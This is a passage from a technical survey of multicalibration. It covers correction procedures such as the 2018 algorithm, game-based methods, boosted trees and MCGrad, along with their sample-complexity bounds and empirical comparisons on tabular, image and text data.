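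A different order avoids this. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, study a version that always chooses the cell with the largest m × d². In the example, it also starts by raising A to 40%. It then lowers everyone still at 30% to 20%, because that cell contains half the population and the cell of B at 40% contains only a quarter. Four more shifts lead to the true rates. All six gaps are 10 points, so the procedure doesn't stop early even with a tolerance of 7 points. Both orders give results that are multicalibrated within the tolerance, but the squared distance is 0.010 for the earlier order and zero for this one.

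Changing the order of corrections doesn't help when errors cancel out within every cell. In the earlier example of sex and age, the procedure stops immediately because the prediction of 30% matches the average rate for each sex and each age group.

Fedorova and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a predictor of whether a language model's answers are correct. They had already corrected the predictor for each topic. Among computer-security answers with a predicted chance between 70% and 80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the model's written reasoning covered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The predictions for the two sets were nearly identical. An analyst can correct such errors only by adding groups that separate the two kinds of answer.

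However, adding groups does not always reduce the squared error, because it can change the order of the shifts and therefore where the procedure stops. Fedorova and colleagues prove that new groups can help only if they either offer a larger improvement than any existing group at some step or are still miscalibrated when the original procedure ends.

### What the correction can cost in accuracy

An analyst with an accurate model will want to know whether correcting it could make it worse. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any base model h, there is an α-multicalibrated predictor p with

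mean squared distance of p < mean squared distance of h + 6α

Both distances are measured from the true probabilities, so the same inequality holds for squared error. The result also applies to a collection of base models, where the corrected predictor does nearly as well as the best of them.

The proof assumes that the analyst also groups cases by the base model's prediction and adds these groups to the collection. For instance, cases that the base model puts between 60% and 70% form one group, and the corrected predictor has to be calibrated within it. This assumption is essential if the procedure starts from 50% for everyone. Without it, if the only group were the whole population, the procedure would move everyone to the average rate and stop, discarding the base model's information.

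*Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) explains why the added groups protect accuracy. Among patients to whom the base model gives a 70% chance of sepsis, the best case for the base model is that exactly 70% develop it, which gives a squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the new predictor is calibrated among these patients, the worst it can do is predict 70% for all of them too, which gives the same error. If it instead correctly gives half of them 90% and the other half 50%, the error falls to 0.17.

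The 6α allows for imperfect calibration, rounding and small levels that the procedure skips. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that a large change to the base model must be an improvement. If the correction changes the predictions by a mean squared amount D, the squared distance from the true probabilities falls by at least D − 4α − λ. With α and λ both at 0.01, a correction that moves every prediction by 30 percentage points lowers the squared distance by at least 0.04.

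The guarantee is weak for realistic tolerances. Predicting 50% for everyone keeps the squared distance at or below 0.25, so a permitted loss of 6α is uninformative once α exceeds about 0.04. Even at α = 0.01, the permitted loss is 0.06, four times the correction's gain in the example of a thousand people at 30%.

Starting from the base model's predictions gives a stronger guarantee, at least when the analyst knows the exact rate in each cell. Every shift then lowers the squared error, so only the initial rounding can raise it. With ten levels, rounding moves a prediction by at most 0.05, which adds no more than 0.05² = 0.0025 to the squared error if the base model is calibrated.

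These guarantees apply to the average over the whole population. A shift can still make correct predictions worse for some members of a group, as it did for the people who were only in A. If the procedure stops before a later shift reverses this, those members get worse predictions than the base model gave them.

### Estimating the shifts from a sample

In practice the analyst has to estimate each gap from the calibration set. If the true gap is d and her estimate is off by e, the shift lowers the squared error on new cases by

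m × (d² − e²)

The shift therefore helps only if the estimation error is smaller than the gap. In the earlier cell of 50 cases, where chance typically moves the observed frequency by 6.5 points, correcting a true gap of 5 points would on average make the predictions worse.

Every shift reduces the squared error on the calibration set, even when it makes predictions on new cases worse. Suppose a perfect model predicts 30% in each of 1,000 cells with 50 cases each. If the analyst shifted every cell to its observed frequency, the squared error would fall by about 0.0042 on the calibration set and rise by the same amount on new cases. The effect on log loss can be much worse. If a cell has 20 calibration cases and none has the outcome, the shift takes the average prediction there to zero. If a new case with a prediction of zero then has the outcome, the log loss is infinite.

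More data solves the problem easily if the analyst knows in advance which cells she will check. For one cell with n cases, Roth shows that with probability 1 − δ the remaining error after a shift is at most

√(2 log(2/δ) ÷ n)

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this comes to 8.6 points. To have the same confidence in 1,000 cells at once, the analyst can replace δ with δ/1,000, which raises the limit to 14.6 points. Getting back to 8.6 points takes a little under three times as many cases per cell.

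But she does not know the cells in advance. In the four-block example, the cell of B at 40% exists only because she used the data to raise A from 30% to 40%. A slightly different sample would have produced a different shift and then different cells. Because each new question depends on earlier answers from the same data, chance patterns in the sample can influence which cells she examines next, so the simple calculation for 1,000 fixed cells no longer applies.

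One solution is to use new data for every check, as *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* does. This makes the analysis easy but requires a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse one sample through an intermediary program that reveals as little as possible about the sample. For each cell, the algorithm submits its current average prediction to the program. Suppose α is 0.1. If the prediction is within 5 points of the true rate, the program reports only that the prediction is close enough. If the prediction is off by more than 10 points, the program returns an estimate of the true rate that is accurate to within 2.5 points. If the prediction is off by between 5 and 10 points, the program may give either response.

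The program also adds random noise to satisfy differential privacy, which means that changing one person's record barely affects the probability of any reply. This prevents the replies from closely fitting chance patterns in the sample, so they also hold for the wider population. Few replies contain numbers, because each reply that does leads to a shift, and the number of shifts is limited.

With this method, the number of labelled cases needed is at most proportional to

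log(number of groups) ÷ (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is again the smallest group's share of the population. Squaring the number of groups only doubles this figure. Halving the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. The table gives the factor by which each bound multiplies the logarithm for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. It leaves out constants, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

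| Aim and method | Dependence on α and γ | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy, one sample | 1 ÷ (α² × γ) | 2,000 |
| Multicalibration, one protected sample | 1 ÷ (α^5.5 × γ^1.5) | 28 million |
| Multicalibration, a fresh sample for every step | 1 ÷ (α⁶ × γ⁶) | 64 trillion |

Multiaccuracy needs much less data than multicalibration because the analyst shifts whole groups, which she knows in advance. Later procedures achieve multicalibration with far less data than the 2018 bound requires.

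Practical versions often omit the privacy mechanism. Halevy and colleagues set aside a quarter of the training data and fit all the shifts directly to it. They point out that the guarantees then cover only the cases used for fitting, so an analyst needs a separate test set to check whether the correction holds for new cases.

### Searching through very many groups

With 20 groups and ten levels, one pass checks 200 cells. If each group is defined by the values of four out of 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are 3.7 million groups and one pass checks 37 million cells. The procedure may need many passes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore asked when an algorithm can find a miscalibrated cell without checking every cell.

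They treat the search as a learning problem. The algorithm takes the cases at one level and labels each with its error, y − p(x). If the predictions are too low for some group, its members tend to have positive labels. To find the miscalibration, the algorithm needs a rule that predicts these labels better than chance. At the start of the four-block example, the average label is +0.1 for members of A and −0.1 for everyone else, so the algorithm can use membership of A as the rule.

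Learning theorists call a method for this task a weak agnostic learner. "Agnostic" means that it doesn't require any simple rule to fit the labels well. "Weak" means that when some rule in the class has a correlation with the labels above a set threshold, the learner only has to find a function with some smaller correlation. That function doesn't need to correspond to any of the original groups. The algorithm moves the predictions a small step in the direction the function indicates, and the squared error still falls by at least a guaranteed amount. The blog post *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024) compares this to boosting, which repeatedly trains a new model to predict the current one's errors.

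Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that a fast algorithm for multicalibration gives a fast way to find a rule that predicts positive and negative labels. The two problems are therefore about equally hard. To find the rule, one runs the algorithm with the labels as outcomes, then guesses "positive" wherever the prediction is above zero and "negative" elsewhere. If the labels in some sufficiently large group lean one way, multicalibration forces the predictions to reflect this, so the guesses are correlated with the labels.

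Agnostic learning is believed to be hard for many classes of rules, so a fast search that works for every collection of groups is unlikely to exist. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. Casacuberta and colleagues note that many algorithms in this field assume a suitable learner is available. In practice, an analyst uses an ordinary method such as decision trees, which may find nothing more to correct even though some group is still miscalibrated.

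## Later procedures and how much data they need

The 2018 algorithm requires an analyst to list the groups, choose the levels and estimate the gap cell by cell. Later procedures drop some of these requirements. Some need far less data, and others turn the correction into an ordinary model fit that runs quickly on millions of cases.

### A game between an auditor and a learner

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, treat multicalibration as a game with two players. The auditor claims that predictions are too high or too low in some cell, and the learner changes the predictions in response. If the claim is "too high", each case in the cell has a penalty of

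0.5 + 0.5 × (p(x) − y)

and every other case has a penalty of 0.5. For "too low", the second plus sign becomes a minus. The true probabilities have an average penalty of exactly 0.5 on every claim. For any predictor, the worst average penalty is 0.5 plus half of its largest weighted cell error, so the learner achieves multicalibration by bringing that penalty close to 0.5.

In the version that needs the least data, the auditor starts with equal weight on every claim, and each round uses one new labelled case. The auditor draws a claim at random in proportion to the weights, and the learner moves the log-odds of every prediction in that cell one small step the other way. The auditor then raises the weight of the claims that have a high penalty on the new case. No single round gives a reliable estimate of any gap, but mistaken steps tend to cancel over many rounds, while a real error keeps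 gaining weight until the learner removes it. The 2018 algorithm needs an accurate estimate before every shift, which is why it uses so much more data. To keep the weighted error in every cell below ε, the game needs a number of cases at most proportional to

log(number of groups × number of levels) ÷ ε²

The drawback is that the finished predictor is random. It stores the predictors from all rounds and picks one at random for each case. Haghtalab and colleagues show with a small example that calibration can then mean little. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common, and one never falls ill while the other always does. One predictor gives them 0% and 50%, and another gives them 50% and 100%. If a coin toss decides which predictor to use, half of the patients who receive 50% fall ill, so the random predictor is calibrated. But neither predictor is calibrated by itself, because the first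 gives 50% only to patients who always fall ill and the second gives it only to patients who never do.

An analyst who wants a fixed predictor can have the auditor use the data to pick the worst cell in every round. At least one round then produces a nearly multicalibrated predictor, and she can find it by testing the predictor from each round. The 2018 algorithm fits this pattern. Getting a fixed predictor this way takes more data, but it can also protect small groups better. Haghtalab and colleagues set the tolerance to ε times the square root of a group's share of the population, so a group with a 4% share has a tolerance of 0.2ε. The number of cases needed then grows as 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors.

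A third version handles cases that arrive one at a time. The learner sees the auditor's weights, then randomizes its prediction so that the expected penalty stays near 0.5 whatever the outcome.

### One fit with shallow trees

The game still sorts predictions into levels. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this because rounding loses precision and the number of levels needs careful tuning. The analyst fits one ensemble of small decision trees that add corrections to the base model's predictions, choosing the trees to minimise squared error. The inputs are the base prediction and a yes-or-no indicator for each group. Each tree makes two splits, for instance on whether the prediction is at least 30% and whether the person belongs to A, and assigns a correction to each of the four combinations. Standard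 boosted-tree libraries such as LightGBM can fit the ensemble.

The trees can split at any prediction, so their sum can apply a different correction for each group at every level. An error that remains in a cell is therefore a chance to lower the squared error further. Jin and colleagues prove that if a predictor's multicalibration error exceeds α, another fit of this kind lowers the squared error by more than α². It follows that if a second fit would lower the squared error by at most s, and rounding the predictions to measure them adds r, the multicalibration error is at most

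√(s + r)

This guarantee is useful only if a second fit would barely reduce the loss further, an assumption that Jin and colleagues call loss saturation. This assumption can fail. Suppose the four blocks below are equally large and the base model predicts 40% for everyone.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Base model | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
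| After one fit | 0% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| After a second fit | 10% | 30% | 30% | 90% |

The base model gives everyone the same prediction, so the first fit can only add a constant, a correction for A and a correction for B. The best such combination is off by 10 points in every block. The second fit can correct the predictions of 0%, 40% and 80% separately, which lowers the squared error by 0.01. The bound is then √0.01, or 10 points, which equals the error left by the first fit. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the base model carries no information. In practice they also let a tree use both of its splits on groups, which would solve this example but not a similar one with three groups.

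Tests of the assumption covered six tasks with tabular data, images and text. A second fit never lowered the squared error on new cases by more than about 0.0001, which corresponds to a multicalibration error of 1 percentage point before rounding. On images of skin lesions, it raised the squared error by about 0.002, probably because it overfit. The tests could not detect any improvement that the software failed to find.

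Compared with older methods, the single fit had the lowest error in five of the six tasks, though its lead on income classification was well within the variation between runs. On the skin lesions, it reduced the worst-group smoothed calibration error from 0.291 to 0.089. A version of the 2018 algorithm that always corrects the worst cell reached 0.239 at its best setting, and a boosting method that fits a separate model at each level reached 0.144. The boosting method's results depended on the number of levels. When it corrected predictions of age from photographs, its error was 0.020 with 30 levels and 0.051 with 100.

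### MCGrad step by step

MCGrad, the Meta system described by Tax and colleagues, repeats this kind of fit but uses a list of features instead of a list of groups.

1. Set aside some of the labelled cases for validation, and convert the base model's predictions to log-odds.
2. Add the current prediction to the features as an extra column.
3. Fit boosted trees that minimise log loss, and add their output to the current log-odds.
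4. Multiply the new log-odds by a single number θ, again chosen to minimise log loss.
5. Convert the result to probabilities and compute the log loss on the validation cases. If it fell, return to step 2 with the new predictions. If it rose, discard this round and stop.
6. Fit the chosen number of rounds again, using all the labelled cases.

The extra column in step 2 turns an ordinary fit into a multicalibration condition. When the log-odds of a case change slightly, its log loss changes at a rate of p(x) − y. Boosting keeps adding trees that lower the loss. If it continues until no tree h can lower the loss any further, the new predictions p₁ satisfy

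E[h(x) · (y − p₁(x))] = 0

If the trees split only on features such as age and country, the average prediction is right in every group they can form, which is multiaccuracy. If they can also split on the previous prediction p₀, a tree can pick out people over 60 whose prediction was between 30% and 40%. This is a cell, and the condition becomes

E[h(x, p₀(x)) · (y − p₁(x))] = 0

One round is not enough, because this condition sorts people by their old predictions but measures the errors of their new ones. In the example with four blocks, everyone starts at 40%, and after the first fit the errors average zero over the whole population, within A and within B. But people now have predictions of 0%, 40% or 80%, and at each of these levels the predictions are off by 10 points. The next round can correct this because its features include the new predictions. Once a round leaves the predictions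 unchanged, p₀ and p₁ are the same, and the condition is exactly multicalibration. Tax and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks to zero as the predictions stop changing between rounds and each round's fit approaches the best possible one.

MCGrad ran for 22 to 35 rounds on three large census tasks. When Tax and colleagues limited it to one round, its multicalibration error more than doubled on 6 of 11 datasets.

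The rescaling in step 4 reduces the number of rounds needed. To avoid overfitting, the default settings shrink each tree's contribution to about 3% of its original size, which leaves the final log-odds slightly too close to zero. Multiplying them by θ, which is usually just above 1, corrects this in one operation. Trees would need many splits to approximate the same uniform stretch because they output step functions.

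Splitting on predictions also creates a risk that a tree will isolate the lowest predictions in the sample, where by chance nobody had the outcome, and push them towards zero. MCGrad therefore requires the sum of p(x)(1 − p(x)) over the cases in each final branch of a tree to be at least 20. This takes 80 cases if the predictions are 50%, but about 2,000 if they are 1%.

Step 5 first compares the validation loss after one round with the base model's. If the loss has risen, MCGrad uses zero rounds and returns the base model's predictions unchanged. This check protects the average log loss but not every group, because the average can fall while the loss in a small group rises. Tax and colleagues also warn that the check may not help if the population later changes.

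One timing comparison of the procedures used census data, with about a million cases for fitting and 300,000 for prediction. With 1,000 groups, each prediction took about 5,000 microseconds for the 2018 algorithm, 1,300 for the single fit of shallow trees and 20 for MCGrad. The first two slow down as groups are added because they have to check which groups each new case belongs to. MCGrad works directly from the features, so its time stays constant. The difference matters for a website that makes a million predictions a second, but not for a clinic that scores each patient once.

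### Where repeated correction leads

In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) analyse a general procedure that covers several earlier ones. Each round fits candidate corrections to the current errors, picks the one that reveals the largest error on validation cases, and moves the predictions in that direction. For squared error, they show that the predictions converge to the closest approximation of the true probabilities that the procedure can build by adding corrections. For other losses, the loss determines what counts as closest.

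This result also shows which groups the final predictor is calibrated for. These can go well beyond those the analyst listed, as the earlier example with seven shifts showed for the people in both A and B.

The speed of convergence depends on the loss. If its slope changes smoothly, the excess loss shrinks at a sublinear rate, so progress slows with each round. If the slope also stays steep whenever the loss is well above its minimum, the excess shrinks by at least a fixed fraction every round. At 10% per round, for instance, 22 rounds remove about 90% of it.

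Ye and Li also justify a common stopping rule. The rule computes √m × |d| for each candidate cell, where m is the cell's share of the population and d is its gap, and stops when no value exceeds α. Shifting a cell's predictions by its full gap would lower the squared error by m × d², so the procedure stops when no such shift would lower it by more than α². Ye and Li prove that the predictor is then multicalibrated. MCGrad's rule puts overall accuracy first and can stop while some cells are still miscalibrated. The choice of rule matters because, in Ye and Li's simulations, running too many rounds of calibration increased the overall error on new cases.

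### Correcting without complete labels

All of these procedures need to know the outcome of every case in the calibration set. A hospital may instead have records of some patients with a confirmed disease and many others whose status it does not know. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to estimate a cell's weighted error from such data:

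(share of people with the disease) × (share of confirmed patients in the cell) − (average over unlabelled patients of the prediction, counting 0 outside the cell)

Suppose 10% of all patients have the disease, and 30% of the confirmed patients fall in a cell. Then 3% of all patients are in the cell and have the disease. If the cell contains 8% of the unlabelled patients, with an average prediction of 25%, the predictions imply a figure of only 2%. The true rate in the cell is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%, so the predictions are 12.5 points too low.

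The calculation works only if the confirmed patients are representative of everyone with the disease and the analyst knows the overall rate. If she assumed an overall rate of 8% instead of 10%, she would estimate the rate in the cell at 30% and correct less than half of the gap.

Futami and Ishida derive similar formulas for other kinds of incomplete data. One formula uses two sets of unlabelled cases, as long as the share of positive cases in each set is known and the two shares differ. They use the resulting estimates to find and correct cells by boosting. For a finite list of groups and levels, the error of the estimates shrinks in proportion to √(log(number of cells) ÷ n), where n is the number of cases in each sample.

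### How many labelled cases

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* determines how many labeled cases are needed to bring the weighted error, summed over all levels in the worst group, below ε. If the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε, the number of cases needed is proportional to 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors. No procedure can do better in general, even with randomized predictions.

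The cube arises because rounding the predictions to levels of width ε leaves about 1/ε levels, and estimating the rate at each level to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases. Ordinary calibration needs less data because a predictor can give everyone the average rate. The proof of the lower bound uses groups that rule out such shortcuts.

The table gives the count for ε = 0.05 with every constant and logarithmic factor set to 1. The true constants are unknown and could be large, so the counts are suitable for comparison but not for planning a study.

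| Task or procedure | Growth | Count at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration, game-based | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
| Multicalibration, 2018 algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 1.3 billion |

Even 8,000 is too low for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the population cannot have a weighted error above 0.05, so it passes at ε = 0.05 whatever the model predicts for it. Keeping its average error below 5 points would require ε = 0.0025, which raises 1/ε³ to 64 million.

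With a short, fixed list of groups, the amount of data needed grows only as 1/ε², because the analyst can estimate one rate for each combination of memberships. Five groups form at most 32 combinations, and 32/ε² is about 5 million at ε = 0.0025. But a predictor that uses only these rates ignores everything else the base model has learned about each person.

The first procedures to reach 1/ε³ produced random predictions and checked every group in turn. Okoroafor reports that Noarov and Roth removed the randomness in 2026, and then examines classes with too many groups to list. The analyst can search such a class only through empirical risk minimisation (ERM), meaning a learning algorithm that returns the rule in the class that best fits a set of weighted cases. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can divide in every possible way. Apart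 from logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed is at most proportional to

- d/ε³ with ERM
- 1/ε³ + d/ε² if the analyst can list the groups, or a finite set that approximates them.

For d = 400 and ε = 0.05, these come to 3.2 million and 168,000 cases. Okoroafor proves that the extra data needed with ERM is unavoidable for any procedure that makes a reasonable number of searches, if d lies between about 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε. The procedure itself may need up to d/ε⁶ searches, or about 26 billion in this example, so its main value is theoretical. Swap multicalibration needs about d/ε³ cases however much computation is available.

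Predicting several properties of a numerical outcome takes still more data. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, give the example of a hospital that predicts the mean, variance and skewness of each patient's length of stay, which it has to calibrate together. Suppose one kind of patient always stays one day and another always stays two. The correct variance for each kind is zero, but an equal mixture of the two has a variance of 0.25. If the hospital predicts only variance and predicts zero for both kinds, it is right about each kind but wrong about the combined group that shares the prediction. Predicting the mean as well separates the two kinds.

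The number of cases needed for k linked properties (k ≥ 2) grows as 1/ε^(k+2), ignoring logarithmic factors. For the three properties of a hospital stay, this is 1/ε⁵, or 3.2 million cases at ε = 0.05. For a quantile and the average loss beyond it, a common pair in finance, it is 1/ε⁴, or 160,000 cases at the same ε.

### Cases that arrive one at a time

A forecaster who has to predict each case before seeing the next cannot correct earlier predictions. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that after T cases the expected total error in the worst group is at least proportional to T^(2/3), even with only three non-overlapping groups. Existing algorithms match this rate up to logarithmic factors. The average error per case therefore falls as 1/T^(1/3). If the constants are 1, bringing it down to 0.05 takes about 8,000 cases, the same as with a fixed sample. For ordinary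 calibration, the best possible total error is known to grow at least as fast as T^0.54389 but slightly slower than T^(2/3).

In the example behind the proof, the forecaster knows the true probability of each outcome. If she reports that probability, her predictions still differ from the outcomes by chance. She could try to cancel these errors by adjusting later forecasts. But the three groups consist of forecasts well above, well below and close to the truth, so any large adjustment counts as an error in one of them.

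These groups depend on the forecast itself. If groups can depend only on information about the case, the proof of the T^(2/3) bound needs a number of groups that grows as the cube of log T. With a small, fixed number of such groups, the forecaster can run a separate ordinary calibration procedure for each combination of memberships, so multicalibration is harder than ordinary calibration by at most a constant factor.

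### Choosing a procedure

The sizes in this table are rough judgements based on the experiments above, not proven thresholds.

| Groups | Labelled cases | Speed needed | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few that do not overlap | Hundreds per group | Any | Recalibrate each group separately |
| Up to about 20, overlapping | Thousands | Low | The 2018 algorithm, which leaves a readable list of shifts |
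| Up to about 50, overlapping | Tens of thousands | Moderate | One fit of shallow trees, with a second fit as a check |
| Hundreds, or no settled list | Tens of thousands or more | High | MCGrad |
| A fixed list, with cases arriving one at a time | Grows over time | A prediction before each outcome | The online version of the game |
| A fixed list, with incomplete labels | Thousands in each sample | Low | Boosting with the estimates of Futami and Ishida |

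## Whether the correction improves calibration and accuracy in practice

The benefit of multicalibration depends mainly on how well calibrated the model already is within groups and on how much data is available. The two largest tests seem to disagree. Hansen and colleagues found little improvement for good models on tabular data in 2024, while Tax and colleagues reported large gains from MCGrad on public datasets and in Meta's products in 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting models, the information given to the correction and the groups checked.

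### Five tabular datasets

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration procedures more than 40,000 times on tabular data, predicting whether a Californian earns more than $50,000, a bank customer will open a term deposit, a cardholder will default, a mortgage application in Texas will succeed, or a household will make at least ten medical visits. The medical survey, MEPS, is the smallest dataset, with about 11,000 cases. The mortgage data, HMDA, contain 114,000 cases, and the income data contain 196,000.

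On each dataset they trained six kinds of model and corrected them with the 2018 algorithm, the game-based procedures, Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. For each method they tried many settings, including the share of training data set aside for calibration, and kept the one with the lowest worst-group smoothed calibration error on a validation set. They then measured that error on a separate test set and averaged it over five random splits. The table gives the averages for the medical data.

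| Base model | Uncorrected | 2018 algorithm | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

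Neither multicalibration procedure significantly improved the first three models, which were already fairly well calibrated. The other three had much larger errors and more room for improvement. Isotonic regression did nearly as well as the 2018 algorithm on naive Bayes, but it did not help the support vector machine, which outputs only yes or no. Hansen and colleagues treated those outputs as probabilities of 1 and 0, so isotonic regression, which fits a single curve to all cases, could produce only two different predictions.

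The other datasets mostly follow the same pattern. Multicalibration lowered the worst-group error by more than 0.08 on all five for naive Bayes, and by more than 0.06 on four for the support vector machine. On the credit data, isotonic regression did about as well for both models. The error of neural networks fell by about 0.01 or not at all, except on the mortgage data, where a game-based procedure cut it from 0.092 to 0.065 and isotonic regression cut it to 0.071.

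### Why six models had the same result

The column for the 2018 algorithm looks odd because six very different models end with exactly the same error. They also have the same accuracy after the correction, 83.5%. The same thing happens for all six models on the bank and credit data, and for several models on the other two datasets.

The likely cause is the share of data set aside for the correction. One option was 100%, which leaves no data for training a base model. In that case Hansen and colleagues started the correction from a prediction of 50% for everyone, so the model they were nominally correcting made no difference. The resulting predictor uses only a person's group memberships. They do not report the selected share, but the accuracy of the "corrected" neural networks fits this explanation.

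| Data | Uncorrected network | After the 2018 algorithm | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.2% | 61.5% | 58.9% |
| Bank deposits | 90.1% | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| Credit default | 81.9% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| Mortgages | 82.4% | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| Medical visits | 86.4% | 83.5% | 83.1% |

On every dataset, the selected predictor is about as accurate as making the same guess for every case. The results are also no longer identical in a second experiment, where the correction reused the training data and there was no share to choose.

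This happened because the settings were chosen using only calibration error, which can be low even for a predictor that tells cases apart badly. An analyst can avoid the problem by using log loss or squared error to choose settings. On the income data, choosing by either score would almost certainly have ruled out a predictor that lost 20 points of accuracy.

We can therefore learn little about correcting a neural network from the 2018 algorithm's results in these tables. The game-based procedures provide better evidence. They kept the network's accuracy on four of the five datasets but clearly reduced its error only on the mortgage data. Hansen and colleagues also plotted the runs at every setting and found that, on the income, credit and medical data, the uncorrected networks were close to the best in both accuracy and worst-group error.

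Small test groups also limit what these comparisons can detect. The smallest group in the income data had about 260 test cases. If its predictions were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfect model would have an ECE of about 6 points in that group by chance. The uncorrected network's worst-group ECE was 6.9 points. The lowest worst-group ECE of any method in the main test was 4.2 points, so the error due to chance is somewhat lower than 6 points, but the network still had little detectable error for a correction to remove.

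Futami and Ishida got a similar result in 2026 with the same six kinds of model on four of these datasets. In 240 runs with complete labels, post-processing did not always reduce the multicalibration error, partly because many of the models already had small errors. Models trained on incomplete labels usually started with larger errors, and post-processing helped them more.

### Images and text

The case for correction is stronger on image and text data, where Hansen and colleagues ran 1,700 corrections with larger neural networks and datasets of 200,000 to 456,000 cases. The 2018 algorithm lowered the worst-group smoothed error by a clear margin in five of six tests.

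| Task and network | Uncorrected | 2018 algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, vision transformer | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.031 |
| Tumour tissue, DenseNet | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Hair colour, vision transformer | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.057 |
| Hair colour, ResNet | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.051 |
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

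Isotonic regression improved four of the six and was the best method for toxic comments. But it left the DenseNet's error unchanged, while the 2018 algorithm cut that error by more than half.

The largest improvement, on images of lymph node tissue, probably overstates what a hospital could expect. The groups were five hospitals and twelve individual microscope slides. Hansen and colleagues shuffled the images before splitting them, so small patches of the same slide could end up in both the calibration set and the test set. On one slide 93% of the patches contain tumour tissue, compared with 0.2% on another, so knowing the slide is almost enough to guess whether a patch contains tumour tissue. A pathologist who examines a new patient's slide has no labelled patches from it, so she could not use the slide-specific part of the correction.

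Part of the improvement for the vision transformer also seems to come from retraining. Its accuracy rose from 96.5% to 97.8% with the 2018 algorithm, but also to 97.3% with temperature scaling, which cannot change accuracy on its own. The network trained on the smaller dataset must therefore already have been more accurate than the original, perhaps because its training settings happened to suit that amount of data.

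### The costs of correcting

The theorem that limits the loss of accuracy applies to a fixed base model. But setting data aside for the correction leaves less for training, which can make the base model worse. For neural networks on the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues found the lowest worst-group error with 40% of the training data set aside. Accuracy was highest with 10% set aside and about 2 points lower with 40%.

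Temperature scaling helps separate the effect of training on less data from the effect of the correction. On the hair-colour task, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.3% with temperature scaling and to 93.4% with the 2018 algorithm, so nearly all of the loss seems to come from training on fewer images. On the product reviews, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.3% with temperature scaling and to 84.8% with the 2018 algorithm, so most of the loss came from the correction.

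Finding good settings also takes time. A full search for one tabular model took one to two hours with 100,000 calibration cases, and longer for images and text. The best settings varied by task. Across the 30 combinations of tabular dataset and base model, the best game-based correction used at least 15 different configurations, and many other configurations did no better than the uncorrected model. The game-based procedures were less sensitive to their settings than the 2018 algorithm on tabular data, but they did worse or no better on images and text.

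Fitting the correction on the same cases as the model would avoid giving up training data. Hansen and colleagues tested this on the tabular data, with mixed results. For neural networks on the two largest datasets, the 2018 algorithm lowered the worst-group smoothed error from 0.058 to 0.040 (income) and from 0.080 to 0.050 (mortgage), with no loss of accuracy. This is probably the study's best evidence that correcting a good tabular network can help. On the credit data, however, the error rose from 0.064 to 0.083.

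Reusing the training data to fit the correction harmed random forests. On the medical data, the 2018 algorithm raised the worst-group error from 0.082 to 0.221, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.121. This is probably because a forest partly memorises its training cases, so a correction fitted to them pushes its predictions too close to 0 and 1.

A decision tree predicts the frequency of the outcome among the training cases in each final branch. It is therefore perfectly calibrated on those cases overall, and isotonic regression has nothing to correct there. On the medical data, isotonic regression left the tree's worst-group error unchanged at 0.170.

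### Why training alone can be enough

In theory, an ordinary neural network might already be multicalibrated. Hansen and colleagues discuss a 2024 proof by Błasiok and colleagues that minimising the loss over a family of neural networks can yield multicalibration for every group that some smaller network can identify.

The basic idea follows from the identity behind the 2018 algorithm, in which correcting a cell with population share m and gap d lowers the squared error by m × d². Suppose a small network can recognise the cases in that cell. A somewhat larger network could then combine the original network with the small one and apply the shift itself. If no network of that larger size can lower the squared error by more than s, every such cell must satisfy

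|d| ≤ √(s ÷ m)

For s = 0.0001, the error is at most about 3 percentage points in a cell with 10% of the population but can reach 10 points in a cell with 1%. Minimising the loss therefore limits the error more tightly in large groups than in small ones.

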